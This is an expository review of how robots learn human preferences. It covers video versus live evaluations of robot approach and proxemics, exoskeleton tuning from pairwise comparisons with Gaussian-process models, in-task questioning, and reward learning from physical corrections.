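A person who sees a robot through a headset knows that it cannot run into her. Researchers have tested whether this changes people's answers by comparing responses to recordings and simulations with responses to physical robots, mostly in studies of how a robot should approach someone.

*Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods* (Woods, Walters and colleagues, 2006) reports a pilot study in which a robot brought a television remote control to 15 seated people from the front, the left and the right. The same people watched a video version with an actor in the chair, and half of them saw the video first. Live and video judgements of the robot's speed agreed for 87% of participants. Judgements of its stopping distance agreed for between 60% and 80%, depending on the direction of approach.

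Of the 14 people who named a favourite direction both live and on video, eight chose the same one each time. The group totals were identical in the two settings, with seven people preferring the right, six the left and one the front. Unrelated answers with those totals would agree 44% of the time by chance, so the observed 57% is not much evidence that video predicts an individual's favourite. Agreement on the least favourite direction was 85%, but 11 of 13 people named the front each time, which would give 74% by chance. Most of the people who changed their favourite switched between left and right, and Woods and colleagues think they had no strong preference between the two. A reward model trained on the whole group's favourites would have learned much the same from video as from the live robot. A model trained on one person's video answers might have sent the robot to the wrong side for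 six of the 14 people, though some of them may not have cared.

In a larger follow-up study, *Methodological Issues in HRI* (2006), Woods, Walters and colleagues tested 42 people, each in two of four situations, such as sitting at a table or standing against a wall. They used a rented flat because people in the pilot had found a converted conference room unhomely. Live and video results largely agreed. In both, people disliked a robot that came straight at them while they sat or stood against a wall, and preferred an approach from the front left or front right. One difference was that, in the situation where the person sat at a table, people rated approaches from the front as more efficient than approaches from behind when they watched on video, but not when they took part live. With about 21 people per situation, the study could easily have missed smaller differences.

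Preferred distances are harder to carry over from one setting to another. In *An Interactive Augmented Reality Interface for Personalized Proxemics Modeling* (Nigro, O'Connell and colleagues, 2024), 24 students stopped an approaching robot at the distance they found most comfortable. In one condition, a small physical robot drove towards them and they said "stop". In the other, they saw a virtual copy of it in the same room through a tablet and pressed a button. The difference between a student's average distances in the two conditions ranged from zero to almost a metre.

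Part of the gap between the virtual and physical distances came from the equipment. The virtual robot stopped at once, but the physical one took about a second to halt and came about 33 cm closer as it did, since it moved at 0.33 metres per second. Some students may have learned to speak early. Nigro and colleagues fitted a statistical correction that predicts the physical distance from the virtual one. It reduced the error by 58% to 88% for the students with large gaps whom they checked. Such a correction could make virtual answers useful even when they don't match live ones, if it also works for people whose data weren't used to fit it.

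The controls people use to move around can also distort the results. In *Virtual reality check* (Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme, 2023), a robot guided 30 people around a small art gallery, either in person, in virtual reality or on a screen. On the way to the first painting, people stayed an average of 0.74 m from the real robot, 0.98 m from the one in virtual reality and 1.98 m from the one on the screen. At the fifth painting, the averages were within 12 cm of each other. The screen group steered with a gamepad, and the six who had never used one kept a greater distance than the four who had. The screen group's early caution probably had as much to do with the gamepad as with the robot. The study found no significant differences in trust or engagement, but with so few people per group it had little chance of detecting any.

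The evidence suggests that people let a robot come closer on a screen or in the real world than in virtual reality. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people accepted a closer robot in reality than in virtual reality. The first walk in the gallery is consistent with this result. De Heuvel and colleagues found that people accepted a closer robot on a screen than in virtual reality. If both findings hold, a robot trained on virtual reality answers might keep further away than people would want in the real world.

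Other studies asked what people thought of a robot they had only watched. Mara, Stein and colleagues (2021), in *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot*, showed 120 people a conversation between an actor and a humanoid robot, either live, in virtual reality, or as a 3D or ordinary video. The study found no effect of display on how likeable or eerie people found the robot, or on whether they would buy one. However, participants did not interact with the robot themselves, and each group had about 30 people, enough to detect only fairly large differences. Video may convey motion less well than conversation. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025), changes to an arm's movement altered how lifelike and intelligent people found it when they saw the physical arm, but not when they saw it on video. A reward model trained on videos of the arm could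 therefore miss a quality that people notice in person.

### From what people say to what they do

Most of these studies compare one stated opinion with another, but *Vid2Real HRI* (Hauser, Chan and colleagues, 2024) also recorded what people did. Its four-legged robot needed someone to open a door. Online, 385 people watched four first-person videos, filmed at the real entrance, in which the robot waited silently, asked for help, turned its head towards the person and the door, or both asked and turned its head. Viewers rated how well the person in each video represented what they would have done, and the researchers treated a high rating as willingness to help. The average rating was 3.37 out of 5 when the robot waited silently and 4.38 when it asked for help and turned its head.

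The researchers then sent 26 other people past a live robot at the same door. Only one of 13 opened it for the silent robot, compared with 11 of 13 for the robot that spoke and turned its head. The videos had therefore identified the more effective behaviour, but they were a poor guide to how many people would help the silent robot, since viewers had on average leaned towards saying they would. One likely reason is that a passer-by may not realise that a silent robot needs help. The live participants were also much younger, averaging 21 compared with 39 online. The two behaviours were easy to tell apart because the researchers chose ones with very different online results. They calculated that they would have needed 6,902 participants to detect a difference between the spoken request and the head movement in people's ratings of the robot's social intelligence.

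Babel, Asenbauer and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Validity of Online Robot Evaluations*, found a similar split among 29 people who rated three service robots online and then in a laboratory. Ratings of trust, fear and how human the robots seemed showed the same differences between robots both times, but ratings of reliability and intention to use them did not. Everyone did the online session first, so growing familiarity could have caused the change. Even so, both studies fit the pattern in Haghani and colleagues' review, where trade-offs often carried over better than the decision to take part.

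### Answers before and after contact

Meeting a robot may change people's preferences as well as reveal them. For *The Effects of Exposure to Different Social Robots on Attitudes toward Preferences*, Vlachos, Jochum and Demers (2016) surveyed visitors to an art exhibition before and after they met two robots. One looked like a machine and interacted through touch, while the other looked human and talked. Beforehand, visitors said they preferred soft materials, wanted to start any touching themselves, and would rather communicate with a robot that could see. Afterwards, they preferred to touch the hard, machine-like robot, favoured mutual contact, and chose a robot that could touch over one that could see.

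These reversals are weak evidence about any single feature. In the first questionnaire, visitors gave their views on soft materials in general, but they later preferred a particular hard robot, which they also liked for its movements and because it met their expectations. They may still prefer soft materials, other things being equal. The visitors had chosen to interact with the robots, so they were probably more open to touching one than most people. A group that answered both questionnaires without meeting the robots in between would show how many answers change anyway.

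*A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021) cites a study in which people let a robot come closer over the first one or two sessions, after which their preferred distance stayed fairly steady. An engineer who asks new users how much room they want may therefore build a robot that they soon feel stays too far away. Waiting until the second or third session to ask would be a simple precaution.

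For *The Six Hug Commandments*, Block, Christen and colleagues (2021) built HuggieBot 2.0, a padded, heated robot about the size of an adult, and tested it through online videos and in person. In the online study, 117 people watched videos of others hugging it and an older robot. They preferred to hug the new one by roughly three to one, but their ratings of how friendly, safe or enjoyable the two seemed did not differ significantly. In a second study, 32 people hugged the new robot. Afterwards, they trusted it more, felt better understood by it and thought robots were nicer to hug than they had expected.

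Those results do not confirm the online vote. Nobody in the second study hugged the older robot, and Block and colleagues had by then changed the new one's voice, clothing and arm movements in response to viewers' comments. The volunteers also knew they were signing up to hug a robot. The second study did test individual features, by having each person try eight kinds of hug with different features switched on or off. When the arms adjusted to a person's body, people rated the hug as more natural and enjoyable, and the robot as friendlier and more intelligent. The videos could not convey this adjustment or the robot's warmth, which people praised in 39% of the comments they wrote after the hugs.

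Video can convey some of what a touch feels like. In *Observing Touch from Video*, online viewers rated a stroke as most pleasant at about 3 cm per second, in line with earlier research, so video may be good enough for choosing the speed of a robot's hand. But the hugging study suggests that people need to feel hugs of different pressures before they compare them.

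## Comparisons made while using the robot

An exoskeleton is a wearable robot that assists movement. To adjust one, an experimenter has the wearer walk with one setting and then another, and asks her which was better. Her answer is an in-task preference because she judges each setting while it acts on her own body.

A setting usually describes a torque profile, which is how hard a motor turns a joint at each point of the gait cycle (from one heel strike to the next by the same foot). In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) described each profile with six numbers. Three were the peak torque, its timing and the time taken to reach it as the thigh moved back, and the other three were the same quantities as the thigh moved forward. Peak torque ranged from 5 to 8 newton-metres, and each timing could vary by a tenth of the gait cycle.

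Eight people tried these profiles on a treadmill while sensors recorded their joints. Each person's hips and knees moved in nearly the same pattern with every profile, so videos of any two would probably look almost identical to a viewer. The wearers could still tell many of the profiles apart, and they tended to choose ones in which the motor used less of its power to work against the leg's own motion. Wearers can easily feel this resistance, though it is hard to see.

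Measuring a wearer's energy use can't always replace asking her which gait she prefers. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019), Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues worked with Atalante, an exoskeleton that moves the wearer's legs for her. Because she doesn't have to make an effort to walk, metabolic measurements gave no information about which gait she preferred.

### From answers to a map of preferences

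A wearer may like a moderate push from an exoskeleton and dislike both a weak and a strong one. Most exoskeleton studies therefore use a Gaussian process, which can place the best setting anywhere in the range. The linear reward often used for recordings can't represent this preference, because its value only rises or only falls as a feature increases.

A Gaussian process gives every setting a utility, meaning its reward to this wearer, and treats all the utilities as uncertain quantities with a joint normal distribution. Similar settings have strongly correlated utilities:

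correlation(x, x′) = exp(−½ × Σ [(xₕ − x′ₕ) / ℓₕ]²), summed over every parameter h.

Here each parameter runs from 0 to 1, and the length scale ℓ determines how quickly the correlation falls as settings move further apart. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) used a length scale of 0.30 in its simulations. The correlation between two settings that differ in one parameter is then 0.95 when they differ by a tenth of its range, 0.25 at half the range, and close to zero at the full range.

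The next step is to connect utilities to answers. Suppose the true gap in utility between A and B is Δ, and the wearer senses this gap plus a random error from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. She chooses A if the gap she senses is above a threshold ε, chooses B if it is below −ε, and otherwise calls a tie:

P(A) = Φ((Δ − ε) / σ),

P(B) = Φ((−Δ − ε) / σ),

P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B),

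where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. This is a probit model with ties.

Baek and colleagues set the threshold at 0.15 and the noise at 0.20. If A leads B by 0.30, the chance of choosing A is Φ(0.15/0.20) = Φ(0.75), or 77%. The chance of choosing B is Φ(−0.45/0.20) = Φ(−2.25), or 1%. That leaves 21% for a tie, after rounding. If the two settings are equally good, the wearer calls a tie 55% of the time and chooses each setting 23% of the time.

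To fit the utilities to the answers, the program minimises

½ fᵀK⁻¹f − Σ ln P(each answer),

where f is the list of utilities and K holds their prior covariances. The second term is the loss from ordinary reward-model training, with probit probabilities. The first is a penalty that grows when similar settings receive very different utilities, and it lets one answer inform the program about settings that nobody has tried. After a single answer in favour of A, the estimated utility of an untried setting rises if it is closer to A than to B, and falls if it is closer to B. The program then approximates the remaining uncertainty by a normal distribution around the best fit, which gives each setting an estimate and a margin of error.

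Researchers treat ties in different ways. Baek and colleagues gave them their own probability, as above, so a tie is evidence that two settings have similar utilities. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, recorded each tie as two opposing preferences, one for each setting, which also pulls the two utilities together. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, discarded ties and so lost that information.

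### Choosing the next setting

Someone comparing exoskeleton settings has to walk with each bad one, whereas someone comparing recordings spends only a few seconds watching bad behaviour. Algorithms for exoskeletons therefore focus more on settings that may be the best than on learning the whole reward.

The 2019 algorithm, CoSpar, draws one utility function at random from those that remain plausible given the wearer's answers so far. The wearer then tries the setting that this function rates highest, so the settings most likely to be the best are tried most often. The wearer compares each setting with the one before it, so 20 walks yield up to 19 comparisons, which would take 38 walks with separate pairs. The wearer can also suggest a change, such as a longer step, and CoSpar records the suggestion as a preference for the changed gait.

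CoSpar must update the utility of every possible setting after each answer. Six parameters with ten values each give a million settings, too many to update while someone waits in the machine. LineCoSpar, its 2020 successor, draws a random line through the setting with the highest estimated utility. It then considers only the settings on that line and those it already has answers about. It also replaces the probit curve with a logistic one, which worked better in the researchers' tests.

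Liu and colleagues chose both settings in a pair by a score:

score = estimated utility + √β × uncertainty.

A large β favours settings about which little is known. The researchers used a larger β to choose one setting in each pair than to choose the other, so that people compared a more exploratory setting with a safer one. They drew 90% of the candidates from a region around the settings with high estimates, and the rest at random from the whole range. β shrank by only 1% after each round, so the weight on uncertainty fell by about 10% over 20 rounds. The search probably narrowed more because of the growing data and the choice of candidates than because β shrank. When the researchers drew candidates without regard to the estimates, the search had still not settled after 20 rounds.

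All three methods learn little about settings the wearer seldom tries. In a simulation with a known utility function, CoSpar found the peak but reproduced the rest of the function only roughly. A reward model trained this way can select a good setting, but may poorly predict which of two mediocre settings the wearer would prefer.

### How well the chosen settings held up

Each of the four studies that tuned an exoskeleton from live answers checked its result with further trials in the machine.

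| Study | Wearers | Parameters tuned | Comparisons before the check | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSpar, 2019 | 3 | 1 | Up to 19 | All three wearers ranked three gaits in the predicted order |
| LineCoSpar, 2020 | 6 | 6 | Up to 29 | Wearers chose the predicted best gait over a random one 20 times out of 24 |
| Ramella and colleagues, 2025 | 8 | 6 | 12 | Most wearers chose their preferred profile over altered versions, but four failed the check on rise times |
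| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 5 | 6 | 20 | Wearers chose the optimised profile over a random one 90.7% of the time |

The three CoSpar wearers ranked the gaits without knowing which was which, and all three rankings matched the predicted order. The three gaits had the highest, middle and lowest estimates, so they should have been fairly easy to tell apart, but three people ranking at random would have only a 1 in 216 chance of all matching the prediction. Tucker and colleagues also tuned two pairs of parameters for one of the wearers, whose rankings again matched.

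With LineCoSpar, four wearers chose the predicted best gait all four times and one chose it three times, but the sixth chose it only once, so the method apparently failed for one person despite an average of 83%. The wearers also wanted different things, so a single formula for a good gait would have suited some of them badly. When Tucker and colleagues tried to explain the answers with a measure that favours static balance, it predicted all of one wearer's choices but only 38% to 75% of the choices of the other five.

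Ramella and colleagues had people walk for 20 seconds with each profile and for five seconds unassisted in between. Twelve comparisons at this pace take about nine minutes, plus the time to answer. After a rest, the wearers compared their preferred profile with versions that shifted peak torque by 2 newton-metres or a timing by 7% of the gait cycle. These are large changes, since the original ranges spanned only 3 newton-metres and 10% of the cycle. Ramella and colleagues suggest that the four wearers who failed on rise time cared little about it once the size and timing of the peak suited them. The second round used new pairs, so it does not show how often wearers give the same answer when a comparison is repeated.

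Their reward was linear, unlike those in the other three studies. All eight wearers ended up with an early peak for the backward push, close to the lower limit of the range. Their agreement on an early peak is informative, but a linear reward is always highest at one end of a range, so the model may have exaggerated how early the wearers wanted the peak.

The 90.7% that Liu and colleagues call "validation accuracy" is the share of choices in which a wearer picked the optimised profile over a randomly generated one. A profile no better than a random one would score 50%. Because every choice involved the optimised profile, the figure is not a held-out accuracy. The experiment's description gives two such comparisons per session in one place and five in another. The percentage fits five, since five people at three speeds, with two sessions each and five comparisons per session, would make 150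 choices, and 136 out of 150 is 90.7%.

A random profile is a weak baseline for comparison. Wearers picked the optimised profile less reliably when the random one resembled it. A harder and more useful test would compare a wearer's own profile with a good standard one or with another wearer's. Without that test, a high score may partly reflect qualities that suit everyone.

Liu and colleagues also report that assistance cut energy use on a treadmill by 14.5% to 15.4% compared with "unassisted walking", in which people wore the 3.8-kilogram device switched off. Compared with walking without the device, the saving was 8.6% to 13.0%, and on an outdoor route it was 4.5%. Only two or three people took part in these trials, and energy use was not measured with a standard profile, so the results don't show how much of the saving came from personalising the profile. Muscle activity in two people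 gives some indication of the effect of personalisation. At two walking speeds, its average peak was 19.0% and 22.8% higher with random profiles than with the optimised ones.

### Preferences at other speeds and loads

A setting that suits a person at a stroll may not suit her at a brisk walk. Tuning every speed from scratch would multiply the walking, but treating all speeds alike would ignore real differences. Baek and colleagues took a middle course and added the walking speed or load to the inputs of the Gaussian process. The correlation between two utilities becomes a product:

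correlation = (similarity of the settings) × (similarity of the conditions).

An answer at one speed then counts as strong evidence about nearby speeds and weaker evidence about distant ones. Their simulations used a length scale of 0.50 for conditions. With three evenly spaced speeds, the utilities of the same setting would have a correlation of 0.61 between the slowest and middle speeds, and 0.14 between the slowest and fastest.

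Nine healthy adults provided the data. Six walked with an ankle exoskeleton at 1.00, 1.25 and 1.50 metres per second, and tried 101 settings at each speed. Six, including three from the first group, lifted weights with an elbow exoskeleton under five combinations of load and prior exercise, with 26 trials under each. After every trial they rated the setting as unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable, and compared it with the previous one.

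Baek and colleagues estimated each person's preferences separately for every condition and found that preferences were more similar between nearby conditions than between distant ones. The trend was in the same direction for all six people in each study, though it was almost flat for one person in the elbow study. On average, people wanted a stronger and earlier push at the ankle as they walked faster.

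The researchers then tested how much sharing answers between conditions would help if each person had tried only five settings per condition. They measured the correlation between the utilities estimated from these few trials and those estimated from all the data.

| Five trials per condition | Ankle | Elbow |
|---|---|---|
| Each condition learned separately | 0.644 | 0.476 |
| Answers shared between similar conditions | 0.720 | 0.526 |
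| Trials that separate learning would need to match sharing | 7.9 | 6.0 |

Sharing therefore saved about 37% of the trials for the ankle and 17% for the elbow. These correlations measure agreement with the model's own estimate from more data, which may itself be wrong about the person. Predicting answers left out of the fit is a more direct test, and sharing helped much less on it. The average loss fell from 0.850 to 0.810 for the ankle and from 1.019 to 1.006 for the elbow. The model typically assigned the actual answer a probability of 44% instead of 43% for the ankle, and about 37% instead of 36% for the elbow. Guessing equally among A, B and a tie would give 33%. Five trials are evidently too few for either method to predict individual answers well.

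Sharing information across conditions did not always beat a cruder method that pooled all the answers and ignored the condition. For the elbow, pooling predicted left-out answers slightly better after five trials, although it reproduced the full-data estimates worse. In simulations where preferences in different conditions were unrelated, sharing performed worse than learning each condition separately. An engineer who wants to use answers about treadmill walking to estimate preferences for climbing stairs would first have to check that the two are related.

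The most practical result came from combining a wearer's full answers in other conditions with only five trials in a new one. The correlation then reached 0.780 for the ankle and 0.601 for the elbow. But Baek and colleagues did all of this analysis after the trials. Nobody wore a setting that the method had chosen, so its ability to find settings people prefer is still untested.

### Memory, fatigue and adaptation

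A person wearing a robot compares what she feels now with what she remembers, whereas someone comparing two videos can usually watch them again. Tucker and colleagues found that users had difficulty remembering more than two trials at once, so CoSpar users compare only the current gait with the one before it. Ramella and colleagues chose 20 seconds per profile after a pilot study, partly so that people would not forget the first while testing the second.

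If memory of the first setting fades, the order of the settings can bias the answer. Suppose the second setting gains 0.10 in apparent utility because the wearer has just felt it. In the worked example, A's lead over B would shrink from 0.30 to 0.20 when A comes first. The chance of choosing A would drop from 77% to 60%, and the chance of a tie would rise from 21% to 36%. Comparing each setting with its predecessor partly protects against this bias because every setting except the first and last comes first in one comparison and second in another. In the elbow study, Baek and colleagues repeated the first setting at the end so that it also took both positions.

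Baek and colleagues also checked each comparison against the ratings. If a person preferred a setting that she had rated lower, she repeated both answers until the two were consistent, and the researchers kept only the final ones. This removes some mistakes, but it makes the data look more consistent than an ordinary user's answers would be. The discarded answers would have been a useful measure of how often people contradict themselves.

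Fatigue limits how many answers a person can give. Liu and colleagues gave people a five-minute break after every 15 minutes of walking and kept each day's experiment under two hours. Fatigue may also change the preferences themselves. In the elbow study, people wanted stronger and earlier help after 30 unassisted curls than after none. The conditions with the most exercise always came last, so practice with the device could also explain the change. If fatigue is responsible, a profile tuned over a long session partly reflects what the wearer wants when tired.

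Baek and colleagues cite earlier studies in which users adapted to assistance over time and their preferred assistance changed with exposure. They suspect a related effect in their own ankle data, where a few badly timed strong pushes may have put people off strong pushes in general. Participants' prior experience also differed between studies. The LineCoSpar wearers had never used an exoskeleton, those in the study by Liu and colleagues already knew the device, and Ramella and colleagues gave their participants ten minutes of practice.

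All the checks in the table took place soon after the tuning, so they are weak evidence of what a wearer would choose a week later. Researchers could repeat a few comparisons on another day and give older answers less weight if preferences have changed. Longer trials would give wearers more time to adapt to each setting, but they would also tire them and make the first setting harder to remember.

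### Questions in the middle of a task

A robot can also ask about its next action while it is working. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, developed a method for deciding when a question is worth the interruption. The robot starts with a set of possible rewards, each with a probability. For each of them, it has already learned the value of every action, meaning the total reward that it can expect after taking that action. It then calculates

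value of asking = expected value of the best action after the answer − expected value of the best action now.

If the most valuable question exceeds a threshold, the robot asks it. Otherwise it carries on.

For example, a car might be stuck behind a slower one, with a passenger who is equally likely to be bold or cautious. Overtaking might be worth 10 to a bold passenger and 2 to a cautious one, while slowing down is worth 4 and 8 respectively. If the car doesn't ask the passenger, either action has an expected value of 6. If it asks and her answer always reveals her type, it can choose the better action each time, for an average of 9, so the question is worth 3. If 10% of answers are wrong, the question is worth 2.4. On an open road where both types would want the same action, asking is worth nothing, however unsure the car is about the passenger.

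Myers and colleagues tested the method on 22 people in a web-based driving simulation, comparing it with a method that asked when the car was uncertain and one that asked at random times. People's agreement that the questions came at important moments averaged 5.3 on a seven-point scale for the new method, compared with 4.0 and 4.2 for the other two. Among those who cared most about speed, the car's average speed differed from their preferred speed by 8% with the new method, compared with 15% and 11%. The new method also asked slightly fewer questions than the others. People rated the car's driving higher with the new method than with the uncertainty method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

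The participants had stated their preferred lane and speed beforehand, and the researchers had told them to answer consistently. They also sat at a computer, so they saw the situation in which each question arose but did not feel the car brake or swerve. In a trial with a real robot arm, a program supplied the answers. The method assumes that people answer at once, which is unrealistic in city traffic, and that they can compare all the likely consequences of two actions. That may be easy for "overtake or slow down", but it is much harder for two small movements of an arm with many joints.

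### People who cannot answer many queries

Some of the people who most need an assistive robot tire quickly when answering questions. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis about a kitchen robot's speed, its distance from the user and how often it should announce what it was doing. Each person tried three ways of answering: a questionnaire, comparisons of every possible pair of configurations, and free comments in speech or text. A large language model turned the comments into rules, such as keeping a greater distance when approaching the person's side.

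The questionnaire took a little over four minutes on average, and the free comments a little over six. People completed about 41 of the 153 comparisons before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes. Participants reported a much lower workload with free comments than with comparisons. They mostly agreed that the rules drawn from their comments suited them, and three occupational therapists judged the rules safe.

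Comparing every pair is more demanding than most ways of using comparisons. Ramella and colleagues used 12 comparisons, which would take about nine minutes at the observed rate of 44 seconds each, although 12 answers might not cover all the situations in the kitchen task. Shankar and colleagues argue that even well-chosen pairs would demand too much of this group, but they did not test a method that chooses pairs.

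The participants also watched videos instead of using the robot. Shankar and colleagues justify this partly by citing Woods and colleagues' study of approach directions, in which live and video results largely agreed. That study did not test people with paralysis, who may feel differently about a robot close to their wheelchair when they cannot easily move away. Because nobody finished the comparisons, the researchers could not compare the behaviour that each method would produce. It is therefore unknown whether these users would like a robot tuned with six minutes of comments as much as one tuned with a dozen well-chosen comparisons.

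## Corrections and other actions people take during a task

A person supervising a robot can express preferences during a task without answering questions. If the arm heads for the wrong place, she can move it by hand to the right one. Her interruption is called an intervention, and the behaviour she substitutes is called a correction. She acts only when she sees a reason to. To turn her action into preference data, an engineer has to decide which behaviours it compares.

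### From a push to a new reward

Traditionally, engineers treated a push on a robot as a disturbance. Under impedance control, which makes an arm behave like a spring, the robot gives way to a push and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, proposed that the robot should change its reward instead. Their robot bends its planned trajectory to fit the push, as in the mug example, and then updates the weights of a linear reward:

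new weights = old weights + α × (features of the bent trajectory − features of the planned one),

where α controls the size of the change. If someone pushes the mug lower, the weight on height falls and the robot replans the rest of the path closer to the table. The update always raises the reward of the bent trajectory relative to the planned one, just as a preference for the bent trajectory would.

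In a user study, people pushed a robot to correct the tilt of a cup, its height above a table and its path around a laptop. In all three tasks, they spent less time and effort pushing when the robot learned from their corrections than when it returned to its original plan. The researchers had chosen the desired behaviour and shown it to the participants, so the study did not test whether the robot could learn personal preferences.

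Pushes are also imprecise. Someone who lowers the mug may tilt it slightly, and the robot would then learn to tilt it too. Losey and colleagues later modified the method to reduce such unintended learning.

### Turning one correction into pairs

The update above uses the push but ignores what the robot did beforehand. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses both. Its data come from an experiment in which 120 people each supervised a robot arm for an hour. The arm picked up coloured shapes and tried to put them in holes of the same colour, and participants could take hold of it at any time. The researchers had programmed some attempts to end in the wrong hole or miss the holes. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would earn them a bonus. In fact, it followed fixed plans, and everyone received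 the full bonus.

Suppose the arm is carrying a red square towards the blue hole, and its position is recorded once per second. The last four positions before the person intervenes are A, B, C and D. Without the correction, the arm would have continued through P1, P2 and P3 to the blue hole. The person instead moves it through Q1, Q2 and Q3 to the red hole. Wang and Fitzgerald tested four ways of turning such a correction into pairs.

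| Method | Assumption | Resulting pairs, better behaviour first |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | The correction as a whole is better than the rest of the plan | Q1–Q3 over P1–P3 |
| Step by step | Each point of the correction is better than the matching point of the plan | Q1 over P1, Q2 over P2, Q3 over P3 |
| Steady decline | The robot's behaviour kept getting worse until the person stepped in | A over B, B over C, C over D |
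| Peak and drop | The behaviour improved at first and then got worse | B over A, B over C, C over D, if the peak was at B |

The real data contain ten positions per second, so a person who steps in after 12 seconds supplies about 120 steady-decline pairs, or about 7,000 if every earlier moment is paired with every later one. For the step-by-step pairs, the researchers resampled both trajectories to 30 points, so each correction gives 30 pairs. The peak in the fourth method can't be observed, so the program alternates between estimating where it was and refitting the reward model.

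All four methods allow for clumsy corrections, because a correction only has to be better than the robot's plan. *Q-OIL* (2026) supports this allowance with a study in which eight people experienced with remote-controlled robots supervised three simulated tasks, producing about 2,000 trajectories. Every participant's interventions were less efficient than demonstrations, relative to the optimal trajectory length. The robot also made less progress just before people took over than at other times. This partly supports the assumption that behaviour gets worse before an intervention, though a stalled robot may simply be no better off than it was a few seconds earlier.

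Wang and Fitzgerald's reward model is a neural network that scores each moment of the robot's motion. Its inputs are seven features, including the direction of movement, the distance to the goal and how clearly the motion reveals where the robot is heading. A probit curve without ties links the scores to the pairs:

P(moment x preferred to moment y) = Φ((score of x − score of y) / 0.1).

A lead of 0.1 therefore gives an 84% chance of being preferred.

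### Inferring the goal and forecasting the intervention

Researchers can't directly observe the scores a person has in mind, so Wang and Fitzgerald tested the reward models indirectly. In the first test, the program had to infer where the shape belonged. It treated every point on a 40 by 60 centimetre grid, spaced one centimetre apart, as a possible goal. Most features depend on the goal, so the same correction produces different scores for different goals. The program assigned higher probability to goals for which the pairs fitted the scores well.

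The researchers used Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the resulting probabilities with a target centred on the true goal. The divergence is zero for a perfect match and would be about 2.8 if the probability were spread evenly over the grid.

In the second test, another neural network used up to ten seconds of scores to predict how soon the person would step in. The table gives average results for corrections not used in training.

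| Pairs used for training | Divergence from the true goal | Error in forecasting the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Step by step | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Steady decline | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Peak and drop | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

Step-by-step pairs were the best single source for inferring the goal. A guess with the right spread would score 0.07 if its centre were about 1 centimetre from the true goal, and 0.70 if it were about 3.6 centimetres away. Whole-trajectory pairs also gave much less consistent results across runs. They supply only one comparison per correction, and averaging scores over a whole path hides where the two paths differ.

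The goal test was fairly easy, however. During training, the program adjusted the scores so that the pairs indicated the true goal, and the test measured how well this carried over to new corrections. That may be why even the pairs from before the intervention did well, though they leave out where the person moved the arm. Participants also usually let go of the arm very close to the right hole, so the end of a correction revealed the goal.

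Steady-decline pairs gave the best forecasts, but it is hard to tell how good an error of 0.94 seconds is. The researchers trained and tested separately on interventions that began before 70% of the planned path, between 70% and 80%, and between 80% and 90%. A full path took about 15 seconds, so in each of the later two groups every intervention began within a window of about 1.5 seconds. Always guessing the middle of that window would give an average error of only about 0.4 seconds. A fixed guess would do much worse on the earliest group, but Wang and Fitzgerald do not report a comparison with one. The test also included only attempts in which the person intervened, so a robot using these forecasts would first have to know whether an intervention was coming.

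Comparing only neighbouring moments worked better than comparing every earlier moment with every later one. For steady decline, using all pairs raised the goal divergence from 0.16 to 0.22 and the forecast error from 0.94 to 1.14 seconds. Wang and Fitzgerald suggest that an intervention is better evidence of recent changes in behaviour than of how to rank everything the robot did.

They also combined two reward models, one trained on step-by-step pairs and the other on steady-decline pairs. The combination's advantage was that it did well on both measures, with the lowest goal divergence of all and the second-lowest forecast error. However, its goal divergence was not significantly lower than that of step-by-step pairs, and its forecast error was not significantly different from that of steady-decline pairs.

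The results held up well for new people. When the researchers left all of a person's corrections out of training, the combined model did not get significantly worse on either test. Among the four single sources, the only significant loss was in the forecasts from step-by-step pairs. But everyone in the experiment had the same goal of matching the colours. Personal preferences, such as how high to carry a mug, may not transfer as well.

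Wang and Fitzgerald did not train a robot on the learned scores, so their results do not show whether such a robot would behave better or need fewer corrections.

### When people step in

The 876 corrections in these tests are only about a quarter of those the participants made. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, count 3,585 corrections in 7,435 attempts by the same 120 people. Wang and Fitzgerald left out corrections that began in the last tenth of the planned path, because they needed enough behaviour before and after each correction to form pairs. Their results therefore describe only the earlier corrections, which are less common.

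When people intervene depends partly on what they expect from the robot. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied this in an experiment first reported with data from 60 people. Half supervised a capable robot, whose plans would have succeeded 75% of the time, and half supervised a less capable one, whose plans would have succeeded 25% of the time. When the robot moved efficiently, or in a way that made its target obvious, people corrected the capable robot earlier, with 14% to 16% of its path left on average, compared with 4% to 5% for the less capable one. The researchers had expected people to trust the capable robot and correct it later.

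The researchers suggest that people judge a capable robot more strictly than a poor one. If so, the same movement could prompt an intervention with one robot and not with another. The evidence is weaker than the number of corrections implies, because each combination of skill and movement style had only ten people, and the analysis treated repeated corrections by one person as independent.

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices who supervised a mobile robot relied on clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping. Some participants deliberately gave the robot time to solve a problem before they took over. When they waited, the robot's worst moment may have come well before the intervention, which would make some of the steady-decline pairs wrong.

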